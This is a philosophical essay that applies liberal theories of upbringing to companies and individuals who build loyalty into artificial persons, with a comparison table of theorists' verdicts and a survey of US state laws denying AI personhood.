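A state that licensed makers would have to decide which designs to refuse, and liberals would disagree about which. The designs considered here are assumed to be for artificial persons, whose interests matter as much as a human being's. A maker could make a mere tool, however clever, fully obedient without wronging it. Joseph Raz, Amy Gutmann, William Galston, Matthew Clayton and Chandran Kukathas did not write about this case. The verdicts given here are inferences from their views on children and communities, and any of these writers might have reached a different one.

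Each liberal thinker weighed reasons for leaving parents alone against reasons for restraining them. Some of these reasons apply equally to makers of loyal minds, some don't apply, and others are much stronger.

### Which of the parents' reasons a maker can use

A company that ships assistants to strangers lacks the intimacy that helps justify parents' freedom. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) treat this as a reason for regulation. They point out that profit-seeking firms and states may lack normal parental instincts and sympathies when they create digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers.

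A woman who makes one mind and lives with it has a better claim. Their intimacy is a reason to let her tell the mind what she believes, but hardly a reason to let her guarantee in advance that it will adore her. A grown child's love is valuable partly because the child has known the parent for years and might have felt otherwise.

Expressive liberty belongs to people with convictions about what gives life meaning. The members of a religious order can claim it, but a company that wants loyal assistants because they sell well cannot. The order's claim is still weaker than that of religious parents, who have to raise the daughter they already have somehow. A state that makes them raise her against their faith forces them to act against it every day. An order that is forbidden to build a believer can still worship, preach and recruit. Its claim would be as strong as the parents' only if its faith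 commanded it to make new believers by building them.

Parents also earn deference by knowing their child. They notice that she is shy, or that she hates the work they had planned for her, and they can adjust. A maker may understand a mind's design far better than any parent understands a baby, but much of what it knows is just what it chose, so it can't use that knowledge to check whether its plans suit the mind. The maker's expertise is a better reason to defer to it on how to treat the mind once it exists. Bostrom and Shulman note that what is good for an AI can be very different from what is good for a human, so an official who assumed that every mind needs sleep and company might do harm.

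Of the liberal arguments about upbringing, distrust of the state applies best to made minds. A government that could dictate the first values of every new mind could impose the single official culture Galston feared, and it would not have to separate any child from its parents. This is a strong reason not to let officials prescribe what made minds should believe, and to hold the state to the same limits when it makes minds. It is a weaker reason to leave companies alone, because a company with a million devoted minds would have the kind of power that makes liberals distrust states.

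### Which reasons for limits become stronger

A maker can have total control over a mind's first values. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss whether this much control is wrong in itself. They ask whether people may engineer new minds that reliably support the rights and privileges of existing humans, and compare this with shaping children. Human cultures routinely teach filial piety through education and admonishment. Building such dispositions into a child's genes would be more controversial, partly because it would bypass the child's own mind.

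They find two differences between engineering a child and making a digital mind that favour the maker of the digital mind. First, parents can leave a child's genes alone, but programmers may have no default and so have to choose some values. Second, an engineered child might have deeper inclinations that conflict with the implanted one, and so feel terribly guilty about disappointing her parents. A digital mind could perhaps be more unified, or its makers could add respect for humans with a "light touch" that left it free to pursue other things.

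The lack of a default suggests that choosing a mind's values is not wrong in itself, but a maker who has to choose some degree of loyalty can choose a mild one. Inner unity may spare a mind some suffering, but it can also leave the mind less able to resist. A stubborn girl may suffer in a strict church, but her stubbornness also helps her resist it. The light touch is more promising, because a mind can respect other people's rights and still have a life of its own. Instilling that respect is closer to teaching a child not to steal than to raising her to live for her father.

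Copying minds creates a political problem that raising children does not. If a company makes 12,000 loyal assistants in a town of 10,000 voters, and each assistant is a person with a vote, the company can win every election without persuading anybody. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a society able to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds.

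Shulman and Bostrom had earlier suggested that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. If a woman made 99 copies of herself, she and each copy would have a hundredth of a vote. This would protect the neighbours, but it would make the copies lesser citizens because of something their original did. A limit on loyalty would be fairer where it worked. Assistants who could vote against the company would affect the town much as any other large group of newcomers would.

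Finally, a maker may profit from the loyalty and then cite the mind's consent in its own defence. Brighouse's example of a government that puts a loyalty drug in the water shows what is wrong with this. Bostrom and Shulman think that nobody should put an AI to work without its informed consent if it can give it, but that such consent is not always enough, because a maker might have engineered it. They add that if employers want compliant workers, an unusually compliant mind might copy itself until there was "an enormous exploited underclass".

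They think it is not generally wrong to give an AI specific motivations, and that makers should aim for minds likely to approve of having been created. They make an exception for minds that would probably be miserable, since a maker could also design a mind to approve of its own misery. The same caution seems to apply to an AI designed to be content with deferring. A loyal assistant will approve of its creation almost whatever its maker did, so its approval is mainly evidence that the design worked.

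### Three makers

The liberal views are easier to compare when applied to particular makers. In each case, the mind can overcome its loyalty only with great effort.

- A company makes a hundred thousand household assistants. They want the company to prosper, care about little else, and trust its judgement over their own. They may resign, but almost none ever wants to.
- Nora, an architect, has her mind copied. The copy wakes with her memories, tastes and opinions, and with an added devotion to Nora that leads it to put her projects ahead of its own.
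- A religious order makes one new brother, who believes its creed and feels attached to the order from his first moment. His makers leave his temperament partly to chance. He lives among the other brothers, who would let him go if he asked.

Under a given view, a case is forbidden if the state may stop the maker from building in that loyalty at all. It is permitted on conditions if the maker may keep the loyalty but must change something else about the design or what happens afterwards. It is permitted outright if the law should do no more than protect the mind from force and let it leave.

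### Autonomy liberals

The assistants badly fail Raz's test of independence, because the company has directed nearly all their desires toward itself. Raz tolerates closed communities because their adult members might have no good life elsewhere, but that reason does not apply before a mind exists. He would still need to answer the nonidentity problem, since his principle allows force only to prevent harm.

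Eamonn Callan considers ethical servility wrong whether or not it leaves anyone worse off, and assistants designed to trust the company over themselves are servile. Gutmann would also consider this design wrong, because the assistants will be citizens. If they defer to the company about wages or taxes, the company has repressed their ability to deliberate, and this concerns everyone because they will have a hundred thousand votes.

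Nora's copy is a harder case. It can reason as well as she can, knows how other people live, and has many desires that do not concern her. Raz, Gutmann and Callan could accept its devotion if it could still conclude that Nora was wrong and act on that conclusion. But Nora was ambitious for herself, and her technicians altered that ambition in the copy while keeping the rest of her character. This is more like the dean's hypnosis of Beth than like designing a mind from nothing.

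Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind might approve or veto later changes to it after seeing the effects. Nora is close to the copy's earlier state, and she approves. But she also gains from the change, so her approval counts for little. An unaltered copy that had to live with the result would be a better judge, although making one would bring another person into existence.

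The company can reply to Brighouse's argument about children who do not fit by saying that it designed every assistant to suit its work. If that reply succeeded, the strongest case for requiring autonomy would fail for the minds whose makers have the most control over them.

The reply depends on circumstances staying as they were when the company finished the design. Brighouse also requires that the life a person endorses be good. If a company goes bankrupt, turns to fraud or sells its assistants' services to cruel customers, assistants who still endorse their work would be endorsing a bad life. They need to be able to notice this and look for something else. So Brighouse would permit all three makers to build in loyalty, but only if the mind could reconsider it and had learned enough to do so.

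### Rawls, Clayton and Ebels-Duggan

Rawls would ask only for political autonomy. A teacher would tell the new brother that he may legally leave the order. Nora's copy already knows this. The assistants would have to judge laws for themselves, so the company could make them devoted to its products but not deferential to its politics. The two may be hard to separate in a mind that wants the company to prosper, since many laws affect profits.

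Clayton's principle against enrolling a child in a view of the good life is the strictest. A loyal mind will probably never object to its enrollment, but Clayton's case cannot depend on whether it does, because then makers could avoid blame by instilling loyalty more thoroughly. He has to object, as he does to genetic design, that somebody else chose the person's ends. Nora, the company and the order all violate the principle, even though the order's members may sincerely believe they are giving the brother the truth. Clayton is reluctant to have officials watch families at home, which gives some protection to Nora and the order but none to the company.

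Kyla Ebels-Duggan's doubt about neutral upbringing is a problem for Clayton here. Parents who try to stay neutral can let the child's temperament and friends shape some of the child's values, but a maker who has to specify every value cannot. The maker could choose some values at random, but would still have to decide which ones to include and how likely to make each. So Clayton's principle may forbid making artificial persons, unless a mind can begin with only a sense of justice and the ability to learn.

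Ebels-Duggan doubts that education can be neutral, and her doubt applies equally to making loyal minds, but she would not infer that makers may do as they like. In *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, she reasons that if every education conveys some worldview, someone must choose it, and the only plausible candidates are the state and the people with primary responsibility for the child. She prefers parents because most of them regard shaping a child's character as an obligation, which the state should not lightly override for reasons they cannot accept. A company that makes loyal minds has no such obligation, so her reason for deferring to parents does not apply to it.

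Ebels-Duggan's test of justification also becomes too easy to pass. She asks whether citizens can accept a policy while continuing to affirm their own worldviews, and she finds this hard to apply to children because they do not yet have worldviews. A loyal mind has one from its first day, written by its maker, so an assistant could accept almost any rule that favoured the company. Ebels-Duggan would need to ask what the assistant's interests were apart from its loyalty.

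She would probably let all three makers build in loyalty if the new mind learned about other ways of life and valued cooperating with people who hold different views. The order could meet this condition while teaching its creed as true. The company would find this harder, because an assistant that cares about little except the company has no obvious reason to value cooperating with the company's critics.

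### Galston and Kukathas

Galston would give the order more protection than he would give Nora or the company, because the order's members are acting on their deepest convictions. But his limits on parents apply to makers too. Nora and the company come close to treating the new minds as extensions of themselves, which he forbids. His ban on servility and his conditions for exit would bind all three makers.

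A person can do humble work without being servile. Schwitzgebel describes a man who graduated from his university in the 1980s and has worked as a custodian in its student cafeteria ever since. The man enjoys the job and has never sought a more prestigious one. He obeys reasonable instructions without treating his own interests as less important than his employer's. Galston thinks that many different kinds of life are good, so he should have no objection to an artificial person who served in this spirit.

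The company's assistants are different, because they defer to its judgement in everything. Galston could use an argument from Schwitzgebel against making them. If it is good to recognise the worth of every other person, it would be odd if recognising one's own were not good too. An assistant that respects everyone except itself is therefore mistaken about who has worth, and its maker is responsible for that mistake.

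Galston would therefore forbid the company's design. Nora would have to give her copy money of its own and the ability to weigh her interests against its own. The order would have to teach the brother what other people believe and leave him able to judge those beliefs. These limits are substantial for a theorist of toleration, and they depend on Galston's 2002 conditions. If Galston required only the two weaker criteria of 2005, the brother might pass as soon as he was free to leave and had some capacity to choose.

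Kukathas would permit all three, because the assistants' consciences tell them to serve and so nobody is forcing them to live against their consciences. He would insist that the law let them go if they asked. His theory has even less support here than it had with children, because freedom of association protects people who form groups with one another, whereas a maker acts alone in creating a person and placing it in a group.

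| View | Company's assistants | Nora's copy | Order's brother | Deciding premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raz | Forbid | Permit on conditions | Permit on conditions | An autonomous person is independent of other people's manipulation |
| Gutmann | Forbid | Permit on conditions | Permit on conditions | Nobody may repress a future citizen's ability to deliberate |
| Callan | Forbid | Permit on conditions | Permit on conditions | Nobody may keep another person's judgement subject to their own for life |
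| Brighouse | Permit on conditions | Permit on conditions | Permit on conditions | Everyone needs a real opportunity to find a good life they can endorse |
| Rawls | Permit on conditions | Permit | Permit on conditions | Citizens must know their rights and be able to judge the laws |
| Clayton | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Nobody may choose another person's view of the good life |
| Ebels-Duggan | Permit on conditions | Permit on conditions | Permit on conditions | No upbringing is neutral, but citizens must value cooperating across their differences |
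| Galston | Forbid | Permit on conditions | Permit on conditions | A person is not an extension of anyone else, and must have a real right of exit |
| Kukathas | Permit | Permit | Permit | A person is free if nobody forces them to act against their conscience |

Only Kukathas would leave the company alone. Liberals who argued for decades about the Amish would mostly agree about the assistants, because the company lacks nearly everything that made the Amish parents sympathetic. They would disagree more about the order, whose members live with the brother and share his faith. Even there, most would set conditions, though they would differ over which ones.

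### Instruments for limiting makers

Most of these views share the condition that a mind must be able to revise its loyalty. A law could require this, but it would have to cover what the mind can come to want as well as what it knows. Schwitzgebel discusses Klara, an "Artificial Friend" in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who is devoted to a girl named Josie. Readers may long to tell Klara that she matters as much as Josie, but he thinks nothing in her would respond to this. Lessons on other ways of life would not help her much either.

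A workable standard might require that strong reasons, such as clear evidence that an owner is cruel, can weaken a mind's devotion. A maker could also design the devotion to fade over several years, much as a child's dependence does, so that the mind would eventually keep serving only if it had found its own reasons to. Brighouse and Callan could accept either approach, but Clayton would reject both because the maker would still have chosen the devotion the mind started with.

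Licensing suits companies because they make many minds from one design. To support limits on how many minds are made, Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people could pour garden debris into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, societies would restrict how often they did so. Prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or get a permit under a quota.

A bond would also make the right of exit easier to use. If an assistant costs $500 a year to run and the law requires ten years' support in advance, the company would have to set aside $5,000 for each assistant, or $500 million for all hundred thousand. An assistant that resigned would then have something to live on, unlike a Hutterite who leaves the colony with nothing. The expense would discourage a company from making more minds than it could care for.

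Nora and the order each make a single mind rather than a mass product, so an independent guardian would suit them better. A court could appoint someone to meet the new mind regularly, away from its maker, and ask for changes on its behalf. The guardian could not simply report what the mind wanted, for the same reason that Frieda Yoder's testimony settled so little. The guardian would also have to judge whether the mind could still want anything else.

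Bostrom and Shulman propose a milder first step, in which at least the largest AI organisations appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds, initially as only part of that person's job. They think this oversight should become better resourced and more independent over time, and that governments should eventually regulate it. An employee of the maker may help prevent careless mistreatment, but is badly placed to object to loyalty that the maker sells.

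They also expect that something like child protection services will be needed, because someone could create, imprison, copy or mistreat a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone else knowing. To protect privacy, they suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then delete its memories of the visit. If that worked, Clayton's practical reason for not enforcing his principle at home would be much weaker. But if the inspector were a person too, someone would have made it devoted to its job and arranged for it to forget much of its life.

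These proposals borrow heavily from human childhood. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that some of the list feels too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The objection fairly applies to the proposals for guardians and bonds, which assume that each mind is a separate individual with a continuous life. It applies less to a rule about revisable loyalty, which would make sense for any mind that can weigh reasons.

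Bostrom and Shulman offered their propositions tentatively. They thought calling for government regulation would be "premature relative to our state of knowledge", and that regulation was unlikely until AI advanced dramatically, to the point of almost human-like personal assistants. American legislators have since begun to act, though not to protect digital minds.

### Current law on AI personhood

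At least four American states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, clarifies that "person" in the state's code excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine.

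Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. The ban also covers plants, bodies of water, weather and nonhuman animals. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which argues in court for animal rights, has challenged the law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law "vague and unconstitutional on its face" and points out that it binds courts as well as legislatures. The case was still pending in June 2026.

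Other states have considered similar bills. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood, and it was still in a House committee in April 2026. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but the state adopted almost no AI rules this year. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor would look for ways to bring back some of his ideas. In September, a Kentucky legislator announced a bill under which AI could not count as a person or be used to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

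The worry about liability is reasonable, because a company should not escape blame for an accident by saying that its assistant was a person who made its own decision. But a legislature can hold makers responsible without permanently settling what the assistant is. In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost, who directs an organisation called The Harder Problem, complains that none of these laws expires or provides for scientific review. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers in which the median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. He suggests requiring legislators to vote again after ten years, or requiring a review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed.

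A state with these laws could still limit what makers do. Utah's list includes animals, and Utah still punishes cruelty to them, so a legislature can protect a being without calling it a person. It could likewise license companies, require bonds and set a standard for revisable loyalty. A guardian would be harder to provide, because a child's guardian acts for someone whose claims the law already recognises. The laws would also protect democracy from votes mass-produced by companies, by denying the vote to every artificial person, loyal or not.

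If an artificial person ever existed in one of these states, the law would presumably treat it as its owner's property, so it would have no legal right to leave. Kukathas permits all three makers to build in loyalty only because the new mind may leave if it asks, so even he would have to object to building in loyalty under a law like Utah's.
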